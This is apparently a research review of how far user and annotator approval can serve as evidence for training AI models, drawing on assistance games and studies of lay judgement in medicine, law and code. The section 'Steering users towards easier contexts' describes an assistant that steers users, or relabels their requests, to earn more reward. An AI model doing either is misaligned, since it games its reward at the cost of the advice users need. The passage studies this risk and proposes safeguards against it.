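Researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend, also treat human behaviour as evidence. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game between a human and a robot, of a kind researchers now often call an assistance game. The human knows her reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome according to how much she wants it. The robot doesn't know the function, but its payoff is the reward the human gets, so it has an incentive to find out what she wants. It is meant to learn her desires without adopting them. For example, a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning should learn to help her get coffee, not to want coffee itself.

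In their simplest example, the human wants office supplies. Each paperclip is worth θ to her and each staple 1 − θ, where θ is a number between 0 and 1 that only she knows. She first makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. At the start, the robot considers every value of θ equally likely. It expects her to make two staples if θ is below 1/3, two paperclips if it is above 2/3, and one of each otherwise.

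She makes two staples. The robot infers that θ lies between 0 and 1/3, with an average of 1/6. At that average, 90 staples would be worth 75 to her and 50 of each would be worth 50, so the robot makes 90 staples. If she had made one of each, the average would have been 1/2. Fifty of each would then be worth 50 and 90 of one kind would be worth 45, so the robot would have made 50 of each.

The human can sometimes do better by not making what she likes best. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her, and one of each is worth 1.00. But if the robot assumes that she always makes her favourite, two staples will lead it to make 90 more, worth 45.9, while one of each will lead it to make 50 of each, worth 50. By making one of each, she loses 0.02 at first and gains 4.1 afterwards. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same advantage in a simulated navigation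 task with 500 randomly drawn reward functions, where the robot did better after demonstrations meant to teach it than after ones that only maximised reward.

Users teach this way when they give a useful answer a thumbs-down in the hope of getting shorter ones. Hausman would have reason to call that click poor evidence, since it understates how much the answer helped the user. But in an assistance game it can be excellent evidence if the learner knows what the user was trying to do.

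How much the robot learns depends on what it assumes about the human. In the navigation task, a parameter called λ sets how closely the robot expects her behaviour to follow her preferences. At λ = 0, it expects her to act at random, so it learns nothing from watching her, just as a developer learns nothing from users who approve of good and bad answers equally often. If λ is very high, the robot expects perfect behaviour and learns less, because many preferences would lead to the same perfect route. It did best with a value in between, which allowed for some mistakes.

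Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the paper, generalised this approach in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He proposed that machines should aim only to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain what those preferences are, and treat human behaviour as the ultimate source of information about them.

### Evidence of welfare or evidence of preferences

Hausman treats people's choices as evidence of what is good for them, while Russell treats them as evidence of what people prefer. The difference hardly matters in the baker's case, because she both wants and would benefit from a contract that a court would enforce. An assistant built on Russell's principles shouldn't conclude from her thumbs-up that she wanted an unenforceable clause.

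Whether approval is evidence of people's preferences or of their welfare matters more when they knowingly prefer something that isn't best for them. Hersch mentions a hungry person who gives her sandwich to a starving stranger. If she asked an assistant to help her give away more than she could comfortably spare, Russell's machine would take her request as evidence of what it should help her do. Hausman would say the request is weak evidence of her welfare, because she wasn't thinking of herself. He could still think the assistant should help, since people can have good reasons to act against their own interests.

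A harder case is a student who wants an assistant to write her essays, even after thinking about what she will fail to learn. If the assistant considers only her preferences, it should write the essays. A developer concerned with her welfare has to ask whether she is a good judge of what benefits her, and an objective-list theorist might well say that she isn't. A developer who serves only preferences avoids that judgement, but will help some people get things that are bad for them.

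The formal game makes Russell's view look easier than it is, because it assumes the human knows exactly what she wants. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), citing Russell's book, notes that people probably can't fully express their preferences about broad matters. The original game also has only one human. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that acts for several people who want different things, and points out that they may behave strategically. Users who rate a shared assistant could do the same, for instance by marking down fair answers about politics to push the assistant towards their own side.

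### When preferences change

The human's reward function also stays fixed throughout the game, but real preferences can change in response to what people are given. *Endogenous preferences, environmental economics, and welfare* (2026) discusses the case of Ljubljana, where people protested against a plan to close the city centre to cars but strongly approved of the result. They may have learned something, such as that the shops would survive. Or they may prefer whatever is already in place, in which case they would have approved of either decision, and their approval is poor evidence that this one was better.

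Some economists try to work out what people would prefer if they were free of bias and error. Hausman has endorsed this approach, but *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* criticises it for assuming that each person has an inner rational agent with stable preferences. The economist Robert Sugden would rather judge policies by the opportunities they give people than by their effects on welfare. *Enhancing welfare without a theory of welfare* (Hausman, 2022) rejects that alternative and recommends using preferences cautiously as indicators of well-being.

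The 2026 article on changing preferences proposes treating them as a range. Its example is a man with standing-room tickets to a football match. He would sell them for €20 when he is thinking about his career, for €30 when he is thinking about the match, and for €100 when he wrongly believes they are for seats. The €100 figure doesn't count because it rests on a mistake, so the tickets are worth between €20 and €30 to him. Other evidence about his welfare can narrow the range, but policy-makers shouldn't go outside it, because that would impose a standard he doesn't share in any frame of mind.

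On this approach, a developer would discard the baker's approval because it rests on a mistake about the courts. But if a reader rates the same story four stars one evening and two the next, and neither rating rests on a mistake, the developer would keep both. A critic's opinion could help decide between them, but it couldn't lower the rating below two stars, even if the critic thought the story worthless.

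## The view that it depends on what is being judged

On a third view, a user's satisfaction settles some questions about a response and is only evidence on others. A reader's word settles whether she enjoyed a story, but a bakery owner who is happy with her contract can still be corrected by a lawyer about whether it will hold up. A developer therefore has to determine which kind of question is being judged before deciding how much weight to give a thumbs-up.

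### Three jobs for an annotator

Coyne asks why an annotator's judgement should change how a model behaves, and describes three possible answers:

- Extension: annotators judge as the designers would, in cases the designers have no time to judge themselves. The designers can overrule any answer they disagree with.
- Evidence: annotators know something the designers don't, either about the facts or about what a community thinks. Their answers give the designers reasons to believe something.
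- Authority: annotators represent the population and have the standing to decide, rather like a small legislature. Their answers give the designers a reason to act even when the designers disagree.

Each answer calls for a different way of running the work.

| | Extension | Evidence about facts | Evidence about a community's views | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing annotators | People likely to agree with the designers | People with relevant expertise | A representative sample, or good judges of public opinion | A random or representative sample |
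| Instructing them | "Which best fits company policy?" | "Given what you know, is this true?" | "Would most people find this offensive?" | "Should the system be able to produce this?" |
| Checking their work | Compare it with the designers' answers | See whether annotators agree with one another | Expect disagreement, and don't penalise it | Expect disagreement, and don't penalise it |
| Combining their answers | Majority verdict | Majority verdict is usually enough | Record the share of people on each side | Use whatever rule is fair, with majority rule as a starting point |

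Developers often mix these up. When OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models in 2022, it favoured annotators who agreed with its researchers at least 75% of the time, which fits extension. It also asked applicants how well they could identify speech that was sensitive for different groups, which fits evidence. Its instructions told annotators to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but didn't say whose idea of harm to apply. Coyne also warns that a company might present its annotators as independent while removing those who disagree with it. The company would then appear to share responsibility that it had in fact kept.

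Instructions can greatly affect how much people agree. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) had three groups of 20 people label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. Agreement in the group asked for its personal feelings was 0.20, again on a scale where 1 is perfect. It was 0.15 in the group given only a short definition of hate speech and 0.78 in the group given detailed guidelines.

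Coyne recommends using factual evidence to judge accuracy, such as whether a medication dose is correct. Whether it is offensive to repeat the swear words in a popular song depends on what a community thinks, so annotators should provide evidence of the community's views. Coyne recommends giving annotators authority over political controversies, such as whether a model should say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer. Who won is a matter of fact, but Coyne thinks the decision to refuse needs democratic input.

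For style, such as whether a model should sound excited or neutral, Coyne recommends extension, perhaps combined with evidence of what customers like, because the product belongs to the company. Ownership is a good reason to let the company choose a default tone, but it isn't evidence that the tone suits the reader.

### From annotators to users

Coyne writes about annotators, and only part of the scheme applies to users. Users can't extend the designers' judgement, since they don't know the company's policies and have no reason to apply them. They can supply evidence about facts, but a developer can't select them for expertise or tell a pharmacist's click from anyone else's. Their clicks are also weak evidence of what a community thinks, because the people who click may not be representative.

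Users also lack authority in Coyne's sense, which comes from representing the public. The man on the train doesn't represent anyone when he laughs at the penguin joke, and he doesn't need to, because the joke was for him. Coyne's scheme doesn't cover this kind of standing, since annotators judge responses meant for other people.

Users also decide what to ask for. If a landlord wants a lease that allows dogs, the lease should allow dogs, and no expert needs to confirm that he wants this. So a user can settle what he enjoys and what he is asking for, but on most other questions his approval is only evidence.

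### The standards of a role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar position through a different argument. It argues that an AI system should meet the standards appropriate to its role, and that the people it affects should negotiate those standards. A self-driving car, for example, should follow the rules of the road, and a general assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant. A good assistant still has to learn what its user wants, but it also admits when a choice has no clearly best answer, leaves that choice to the user, and may refuse to harm other people.

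They argue first that a preference can come from several judgements. Someone choosing between two drafts might judge each for accuracy, clarity and tone, weigh those judgements against one another, and then click on one. The click records the choice but not the reasons for it. Some choices also have no best option overall. A person deciding whether to leave a poor democracy for a rich dictatorship may be unable to rank the two, and a single score would hide that.

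They add that most preference data isn't about annotators' own preferences. Developers ask annotators questions such as how well a response follows its instructions, and the answers are judgements of "goodness-of-a-kind". A vegetarian, for example, can judge that a roast beef recipe is a good one without wanting to eat roast beef. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) adopts this reading, and *Positive Alignment* (2026) takes up the further idea that the standards of a role may sometimes override preferences.

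How well real data fits this description depends on how carefully annotators work. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) examined the reasons annotators gave after guidance to focus on substance. About 90% of the reasons mentioned criteria close to the ones the project cared about, 5.9% mentioned style, and 1.4% mentioned things like agreement with the user. The annotators may not have known or admitted what swayed them, but they were at least trying to apply a standard. By contrast, *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that one annotator rated the same ordinary reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100, which is hard to read as a judgement of any kind.

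### Sorting dimensions instead of subjects

A single response usually raises several questions, so it is too coarse to sort requests by subject, with approval as the goal in entertainment and as evidence in medicine and law. Coyne therefore recommends dividing annotation into separable dimensions, aspects of a response that people can judge one at a time, and handling each in the way that suits it. Even helpfulness breaks down into correctness, coherence, complexity and length. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss a compatible design, in which a developer trains a separate reward model for each value and adjusts how much each model counts depending on the context.

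Together, these proposals suggest that the value of user approval depends on which dimension is being judged, and that the subject affects how much each dimension counts. The table below applies this to six requests, starting with those where satisfaction matters most.

| Request | What the user can settle | What the user's approval is only evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| A bedtime story | Whether the parent enjoys reading it aloud | Whether the child enjoys it and settles down |
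| A companion's chat | Whether the conversation is enjoyable | Whether the relationship is good for the user |
| A eulogy | Whether it says what the speaker wants to say | Whether the facts are right and the mourners find it fitting |
| A lease | Which terms the landlord wants to offer | Whether a court would enforce them |
| A bug fix | What the program is supposed to do | Whether it now does that without breaking anything else |
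| A dosage question | Whether the answer is as brief as the user wanted | Whether the dose is correct and safe for the patient |

The bedtime story belongs at the top because most of its purpose is to give pleasure, though mainly to the child. The companion's chat is the hardest to place, since people disagree about whether enjoyable company is enough. Even with the dosage question, the user's preferences matter for things like length, but nobody would call an answer good if it gave the wrong dose.

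### A comforting message about a symptom

A man's lower back has hurt for two weeks, and he has been lying awake convinced he has cancer. He asks an assistant to write him something comforting.

He is the authority on whether the message comforts him. If it calms him, it has comforted him, even if a doctor finds it sentimental.

Accuracy doesn't depend on how he feels. The assistant can truthfully tell him that cancer is a rare cause of back pain and that most new back pain eases within weeks, but it can't promise that he doesn't have cancer. Such a promise might help him sleep better, but it would still be unfounded.

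Whether he should see a doctor depends on facts he may not have mentioned, so the assistant may have to ask about them before advising him. If he has also gone numb between the legs or lost control of his bladder, he needs emergency care, because something may be pressing on the nerves at the base of his spine. If he has no warning signs and the pain is easing, he may reasonably wait. He can decide whether to take the advice, but he will have trouble judging whether it is right because he doesn't know which symptoms matter.

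Suppose that the assistant could send one of three replies, with invented scores out of 10.

| Reply | Comfort | Accuracy | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promises him that nothing is wrong | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| Reassures him warmly, explains the odds and lists the warning signs | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Lists the warning signs and nothing else | 2 | 9 | 9 |

If his thumbs-up reflects only comfort, he will favour the empty promise. If comfort, accuracy and advice are weighted equally, the warm and informative reply averages 8.3, the bare list 6.7 and the promise 3.7. If accuracy and advice split the remaining weight equally, the promise scores highest only when comfort has more than 80% of the total weight.

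Research on doctors supports measuring comfort separately from information. *Cognitive and affective reassurance and patient outcomes in primary care* (Pincus, Holt and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 16 studies of consultations, many with patients whose pain had no clear cause. In eight studies, explaining symptoms and discussing treatment was associated with patients being more satisfied, feeling more able to cope or worrying less immediately afterwards. In seven, it was associated with better symptoms later. Warmth and empathy had mixed links with satisfaction, and in three of the stronger studies they were associated with worse symptoms or less improvement.

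These studies were observational, so their results may reflect doctors comforting the patients who were doing worst. Two of the three worrying studies adjusted for how ill patients were at the start, which makes that explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. *Patient-centered consultations for persons with musculoskeletal conditions* reports that later research has linked relationship building and general reassurance to patients' outcomes. *Testing a Model of Consultation-based Reassurance and Back Pain Outcomes* found that patients who felt reassured were notably more satisfied. General reassurance was also associated with slightly less pain three months later, but not with less disability.

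Some psychologists think comfort gets in the way of explanation, because a patient who already feels better has less reason to listen. The family doctors interviewed for *‘No need to worry’* believed instead that patients have to feel safe before they can change their minds. If the doctors are right, the man's comfort also helps him take in the list of warning signs, and a developer who scored only accuracy and advice would miss why the warm reply works.

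### Whether the dimensions stay apart

Sorting by dimension is less useful if training a model on one dimension damages another. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) reports an experiment in which five models were trained on conversations with replies rewritten to sound warmer. The models' error rates rose by about 7 percentage points on average, and the gap between warm and original models reached 12 points when users expressed sadness. Two models trained on cold versions of the same conversations did about as well as the originals or better, which suggests that warmth was the cause.

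Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute this. They trained three small models on similar conversations, using either the original replies or versions made warmer. The original replies often did at least as much damage as the warm ones. One model's score on school mathematics fell from 0.82 to 0.55 with the original replies and to 0.59 with the warm ones. When they trained the same model on a smaller set of examples chosen to match the tests, its mathematics score didn't fall, even with warm replies.

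The two results may differ because of model size. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their cold comparison on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters, while Shi and colleagues used models with about 8 billion, which may lose skills more easily in any further training. But even with the better-matched examples, warm training lowered all three of Shi and colleagues' models' scores on an honesty test, in one case from 0.50 to 0.27. Matching the tone to the task gave higher honesty scores than uniform warmth in all three. So warmth needn't make a model worse at mathematics, but a developer who rewards it everywhere should check honesty separately.

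Their method for matching tone also shows the limits of sorting by subject. They gave medical examples a professional tone and emotional-support examples a warm one, but the man with back pain needs both. They acknowledge that real requests mix needs this way. When they added emotional remarks to medical questions, one untrained model's accuracy fell from 0.43 to 0.29, partly because it sometimes referred people to crisis services instead of answering.

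Human judges may also have trouble rating each dimension separately. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) suggests that people are more likely to believe a statement if it sounds confident, so an annotator's accuracy score may partly reflect tone. Asking about accuracy and tone in separate questions won't fix this. The annotator or someone else has to check the claim.

### Who sets the weights

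Developers who score each dimension separately still have to combine the scores to choose one reply. Coyne answers that everyone has this problem, because annotators who give a single overall rating also weigh the dimensions but don't state the weights. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* describes ratings that annotators seem to construct on the spot from whatever criterion stands out to them. One annotator might notice the warmth of the reply about back pain and another its length, and the developer would see only the two ratings.

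Coyne then proposes applying the three models to the weights, asking whether the designers, the evidence or a representative body should settle them. This raises the same question about the weights, but in a more manageable form. Evidence can show how often people with back pain miss an emergency when nobody mentions the warning signs, but someone has to decide how many sleepless nights are acceptable to prevent one missed emergency.

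Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think people can usually agree on the weights within a narrow task, such as quality against cost when buying groceries. They suggest that the weights could change with the context, or that users could choose a mode. They also mention ways of combining values in which a high score on one can't always make up for a low score on another. A developer could require every reply about a symptom to score at least 5 for advice, then choose the most comforting reply that qualifies. The empty promise would then be rejected whatever the weights, and the man could still choose how gently he wants the news. Whether he could also waive the minimum depends on how authority is divided between users and developers, which is disputed.

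*Position* (2026) objects that negotiation isn't enough to justify a standard, because the people negotiating may have unacceptable values and the process may endorse them. It proposes requirements that nobody can negotiate away. These protect against a bad agreement, but somebody has to choose them, and the people who would have lost the negotiation may dispute them too.

### Classifying a disputed case

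Checking whether annotators agree is an unreliable way to tell taste from fact, because disagreement usually reflects different tastes or readings but sometimes means that one side is wrong. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that annotators' preferences diverged on 39% of the comparisons in one dataset and 24% in another. Length played a part in about 40% of those disagreements, and ambiguous requests in about a fifth. Errors in the responses played a part in 14% of the disagreements in one dataset and 24% in the other, because some annotators missed the errors or thought they mattered less.

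Agreement among raters is no more reliable. Röttger and colleagues produced it by giving annotators detailed guidelines, and a group of bakers would all wrongly accept the unenforceable clause.

It is better to apply the fixed-satisfaction test to one dimension at a time. One user in Zhang and colleagues' data asked for a refried-bean recipe in the style of Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky". If the nonsense words delight the user, no further fact could make them a failure for her. But whether the beans are edible depends on the cooking time, however much she likes the verse. Another user asked a model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response described itself as a server, and the other imitated a server's command prompt. The request was ambiguous, so neither taste nor expertise settles which response was right, and the assistant could have asked which the user wanted.

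Moral questions are harder, as when annotators disagreed about whether a model should explain acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. People who think there is a fact about how animals may be treated will want evidence from those who understand the issue, while others will want a decision from those with the right to make it. Coyne accepts that choosing between the models is in effect a metaethical question, about what moral judgements are. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) adds that RLHF treats deep moral commitments and surface preferences alike, so the usual data won't show developers which kind of disagreement they face.

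Developers can't wait for philosophers to agree, but they can compare how much harm each kind of mistake would do. If they treat a question of taste as one of fact, an expert may impose a duller joke, which is less serious than someone taking the wrong dose because a question of fact was treated as one of taste. When the classification is in doubt and the stakes are high, it is safer to treat approval as evidence and look for other evidence too.

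### Steering users towards easier contexts

Judging different contexts by different standards creates another problem if some standards are easier to meet. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine a system whose reward depends on the context and which tries to maximise its total reward across contexts. Such a system has an incentive to move users into the contexts that give the most reward and keep them there.

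Suppose an assistant earns an average of 0.6 for each message about diagnosing back pain and 0.9 for each message of comfort. Ten messages about the diagnosis earn 6.0. If the assistant sends two and then spends the other eight on how hard the man's week has been, it earns 1.2 plus 7.2, or 8.4. He may rate every message sincerely and still never hear about the warning signs. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) describes a related danger, in which a system manipulates people into giving it better feedback. Here the assistant can earn more by changing what he rates, without distorting his ratings.

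One answer is to limit the system's aims to its current reply, so that it gains nothing from what the user asks next. A developer could also try to balance the rewards so that no context yields more reward than another, though the balance would have to hold for every kind of conversation.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest a third answer, giving the system incomplete preferences. It would rank the ways of handling ten messages about back pain, and separately rank the ways of handling two about back pain and eight about his week. But it would have no preference between the two sequences, so the difference between 6.0 and 8.4 would give it no reason to change the subject. The idea builds on the philosopher Elliott Thornley's proposal for systems that neither seek nor resist being switched off. Nobody yet knows how to build such preferences into large systems reliably, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues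 note that an existing training scheme for the shutdown problem may not work for changes of context.

Even that wouldn't stop an assistant from relabelling a request. If the assistant decides whether the man's first message is medical or emotional, it can choose the easier standard without steering the conversation. A developer can reduce this risk by having something else classify the message, and by scoring advice on every reply that mentions a symptom, including replies about his week.

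## How well approval tracks success in medicine, law and code

The man with back pain can't settle whether the advice he gets is right, but he may judge it well or badly, depending partly on what he knows and partly on how much of its quality he will ever see. Economists have studied the same problem in ordinary buyers since the 1970s.

### Search, experience and credence goods

Phillip Nelson (1970), in *Information and Consumer Behavior*, separated the qualities buyers can check before they pay, such as the style of a dress, from those they discover only by using the product, such as the taste of a brand of tinned tuna. Economists call these search qualities and experience qualities. Michael Darby and Edi Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence qualities, which buyers can't judge reliably even after use. One of their examples is an appendix operation,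 which helps only if the appendix was diseased but leaves the patient feeling much the same either way. A credence good is a product or service whose important qualities are mostly credence qualities.

Darby and Karni studied fraud, which is easier when the same person diagnoses a fault and sells the repair. An assistant can't overcharge the bakery owner, but it does both jobs. It tells her what her contract needs, then supplies a draft that appears to meet that need.

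The labels fit particular qualities better than whole fields, since every field has some of each.

| Field | Visible on reading | Visible in use | May never become visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Whether the answer is clear and brief | Whether a cream stops an itch | Whether an antibiotic was necessary |
| Law | Whether a letter names the right tenant | Whether the landlord returns the deposit | Whether an untested clause would hold up in court |
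| Code | Whether a page has the layout the user asked for | Whether the program crashes | Whether an attacker could get in |

A programmer notices a crash within seconds of running the code, but code with a security hole can run for years without any visible problem. If she gives a thumbs-up after reading the code but before running it, she doesn't yet know whether it crashes.

People can also draw the wrong conclusion from experience. Someone who takes an antibiotic for a cold will usually feel better within a week or two, as they would have without it. Even after watching their recovery closely, they don't know whether the pill helped, because they can't compare it with how the same cold would have gone untreated.

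### Patient satisfaction and patients' health

Doctors have been judged by approval ratings for much longer than AI developers have. American health plans use satisfaction surveys to evaluate doctors and sometimes to help set their pay. In *The Cost of Satisfaction*, Fenton, Jerant and colleagues (2012) examined whether satisfied patients fared better. They used survey answers from 51,946 American adults to score how satisfied each person was with their doctors, then tracked their use of health care through the next year. They also checked death records for 36,428 of these adults, over an average of 3.9 years.

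"The Cost of Satisfaction" compared the most and least satisfied quarters of patients, adjusting for age, income, insurance, illness and earlier use of care. The most satisfied quarter's care cost 8.8% more, and their prescriptions cost 9.1% more. They also had 12% higher odds of a hospital stay and a 26% higher risk of dying during the follow-up.

Perhaps satisfied patients got what they asked for, including drugs and procedures they didn't need, and some of these harmed them. But illness could produce the same figures without any harmful treatment, because very sick people see their doctors more, may get more attention from them, and are more likely to die. Friedberg, Safran and Schneider (2012), in *Satisfied to Death*, suggested soon afterwards that the result might be spurious. Sanghavi, McWilliams and colleagues (2021), in *Association of Low-Value Care Exposure With Health Care Experience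 Ratings*, spelled out the objection about illness.

Fenton and colleagues had partly anticipated the objection that illness explains the link between satisfaction and death. Their satisfied patients reported better health than the dissatisfied ones, and the satisfied patients' extra risk of death rose to 44% when the analysis excluded people who had several chronic diseases and rated their own health as poor. This makes illness a less convincing explanation, though surveys can miss a good deal about how sick someone is.

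Sanghavi and colleagues avoided the difficulty by measuring care and ratings in separate samples of the same professionals' patients, with very little overlap. They used records from Medicare, the American public insurance programme mainly for older people, to measure how often the patients of 100,743 primary care professionals received eight services that seldom help, such as early scans for ordinary back pain. If patients rewarded unnecessary care, the professionals whose patients received the most should have had clearly better ratings. The study divided the professionals into ten equal groups by how much of this care their patients received. Average scores differed by no more than 0.058 points out of 10 between any two groups, except on one question about waiting times.

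This should reassure doctors who fear that refusing a scan will ruin their ratings. But patients didn't mark wasteful care down either, which is less encouraging for anyone using ratings to find good doctors.

Patients can even rate single visits slightly higher when the care is worse. Kambam, Salehian and colleagues (2024), in *Association Between Antibiotic Receipt and Provider Rating Within a National Telemedicine Practice*, examined 47,695 rated video consultations for bronchitis and infections such as colds, excluding patients who might have needed antibiotics for another reason. Patients gave five stars to 97.7% of visits that ended with an antibiotic, 95.6% of those with some other prescription, and 92.4% of those with none. The differences remained after adjustment for diagnosis and visit length.

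In the raw figures, 14.8% of rated visits included an unneeded antibiotic. The share was 15.2% among five-star visits and 7.2% among visits with lower ratings. A patient's approval was therefore very weak evidence of worse treatment. But the practice had trained its doctors to explain why antibiotics wouldn't help, and more than nine in ten patients who left with no prescription still gave five stars, so good care didn't lower those doctors' ratings much.

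In *Are Patient Views about Antibiotics Related to Clinician Perceptions, Management and Outcome?*, a study of people with coughs in several countries, going without an antibiotic lowered satisfaction only among those who had hoped for one. Clinicians' guesses about who was satisfied matched patients' answers 89% of the time, but this was hardly better than chance because 95% of patients were satisfied. A clinician who prescribes to please may therefore misjudge the patient's satisfaction as well as the infection.

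### Lay judgements of AI medical answers

Someone using an assistant often has only a few paragraphs to judge, rather than the whole visit a patient has when rating a doctor. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, tested how well people judge such paragraphs. They took 150 questions from a website where doctors answer the public and had GPT-3, a long-superseded model, answer them too. Four physicians sorted the AI answers into high and low accuracy. In one experiment, 96 lay people each rated ten answers without knowing who or what had written them.

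| Source of the answer | Judged valid | Trustworthy (1–5) | Complete and satisfying (1–5) | Would follow the advice (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.03 | 4.00 |
| AI, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.77 | 3.85 |
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.55 | 3.68 |

On average, readers preferred the accurate AI answers to the inaccurate ones, but only slightly. Physicians put 56% of the AI answers in the high-accuracy group. At these approval rates, when a lay reader judges an answer valid, the chance that it belongs in that group rises from 56% to only 58%. When a reader judges it not valid, the chance falls to 33%, but readers seldom did so.

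The physicians' verdicts weren't perfect either. They knew that an AI had written the answers they sorted, and in a further test, physicians rated AI answers below doctors' answers only when they knew the source. "Low accuracy" also included answers that most of the physicians had only marked "maybe". Some of the doctors' answers were hastily typed, which may be why readers liked them least. Newer models make fewer mistakes, so an approved answer is more likely to be right today, but that doesn't make lay readers better at spotting the remaining mistakes.

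Other graders have disagreed even more. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes an experiment by Zada and colleagues in which experts and non-experts graded 94 ChatGPT answers to people trying to diagnose themselves. The two groups agreed on only 34% of the answers, including 31% that both called correct.

People may also have firm but wrong expectations. Doctors in India often prescribe antibiotics and injections that guidelines advise against. In *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict*, Raghunath, Thies and Jain (2026) showed 100 adults in Bangalore pairs of chatbot conversations about a cold, a toddler's diarrhoea and a tension headache. Both chatbots reached the same correct diagnosis, but only one followed the guidelines. For the cold, it recommended rest and fluids, with paracetamol if the fever rose, while the other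 prescribed five days of antibiotics. Most participants said they would accept the advice of the chatbot that broke the guidelines.

These people weren't short of experience, but recovering after antibiotics may have taught them the wrong lesson.

The researchers then added a short explanation to the guideline advice, such as that antibiotics treat bacterial infections and not colds. A new group of 100 people shifted towards that advice, whatever their level of education. So the original preference was partly due to a missing fact, although everyone came from a single campus and judged made-up cases. The explanation did not necessarily make them better judges. They may have believed it because it sounded sensible, and a chatbot can make a false explanation sound sensible too.

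### Acting on a chatbot's advice

*Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which 600 lay people in Germany read a real patient's description of symptoms and decided whether it called for emergency care, an ordinary appointment or treatment at home. They then saw advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, an app built to assess symptoms, and decided again. With Ada, the share of correct decisions rose from 53.2% to 64.5%. With ChatGPT, it barely changed, going from 54.8% to 54.2%.

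People who read ChatGPT's advice gained nothing from it. Had they been able to tell good advice from bad, they would have gained something from almost any adviser, by accepting only the advice that improved on their own judgement. They read a saved answer and couldn't ask questions, so a live conversation might have gone better. But the researchers also interviewed 24 other people who had used the tools live, and some of them trusted the advice more because it seemed personal or felt like social contact, neither of which makes it more accurate.

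*Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025) reviewed 19 studies of such decisions. Language models working alone were right 57.8% to 76.0% of the time, and lay people 47.3% to 62.4%. An advantage of that size could easily be lost when a person uses the model's answer to make the decision.

A larger trial, *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025), found a much bigger loss. It gave medical scenarios to 1,298 people in Britain, some of whom used a chatbot while the rest used whatever they would normally use at home. When given the full scenario directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, no better than the comparison group. Users often left out important details,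 and someone who doesn't know which details matter can't tell that leaving them out made the answer worse.

Better-informed patients aren't always more satisfied. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) reports an experiment in which 83.3% of patients with access to a chatbot were very satisfied with their medical visit, compared with about 86% of patients without it. That difference may be due to chance, but the patients with the chatbot also reported significantly less smooth communication and less intention to follow the doctor's advice. Their physicians, however, thought these patients were better prepared and communicated more clearly. The patients may have arrived expecting more, in which case their lower ratings don't necessarily mean the visits were worse.

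### Legal advice

Laypeople can be just as receptive to AI advice about the law. *Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Seabrooke et al., 2025) reports three experiments with 288 people, who read legal advice written by ChatGPT or by lawyers. When they didn't know the source, they were more willing to act on ChatGPT's advice than on the lawyers'. In another experiment, people asked to guess the source scored 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. ChatGPT's answers tended to be shorter and to use more complex language, which may have made them sound more authoritative.

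The experiments measured willingness to act on the advice, not whether it was right, so they don't show that anyone preferred bad advice to good. They do suggest that a lawyer's training gives her answers no obvious advantage with lay readers. A developer who ranked legal answers by lay preference could therefore easily rank them in the wrong order.

The outcome of a legal matter is often weak evidence of whether the advice was good. Most contracts never reach a court, and when a dispute does, a client can lose after good advice or win after bad advice. Suppose that well-prepared claims succeed 70% of the time and badly prepared ones 50%. A client who initially thought both kinds equally likely should, after winning, think it 58% likely that her claim was well prepared. Three wins in a row would raise that to 73%, but few people go to court three times with the same adviser. Even if the baker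 lost a case, she would need someone to explain whether the clause caused the loss.

### Confidence in code

Users can misjudge AI help even in programming, where they seem best placed to judge it because they are often trained and can run the result. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports an example from a trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen developers completed 246 real tasks on software projects they knew well, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI tools.

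The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer with AI.

The developers were experts, and time is measurable, but each developer did each task only once, so they couldn't compare how long it took with how long it would have taken without AI. They may also have found the work easier and mistaken that for speed, in which case their approval accurately reflected the effort involved but not the time.

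The slowdown finding is out of date. METR began a second study in August 2025 and reported early results in February 2026. Developers from the original trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less, although both estimates were too uncertain to rule out no change. METR thought the true speed-up was probably larger, because many developers had refused to submit tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. The developers' favourable opinion of the tools now fits the results better, but it was just as favourable in the original trial, when the tools slowed them down.

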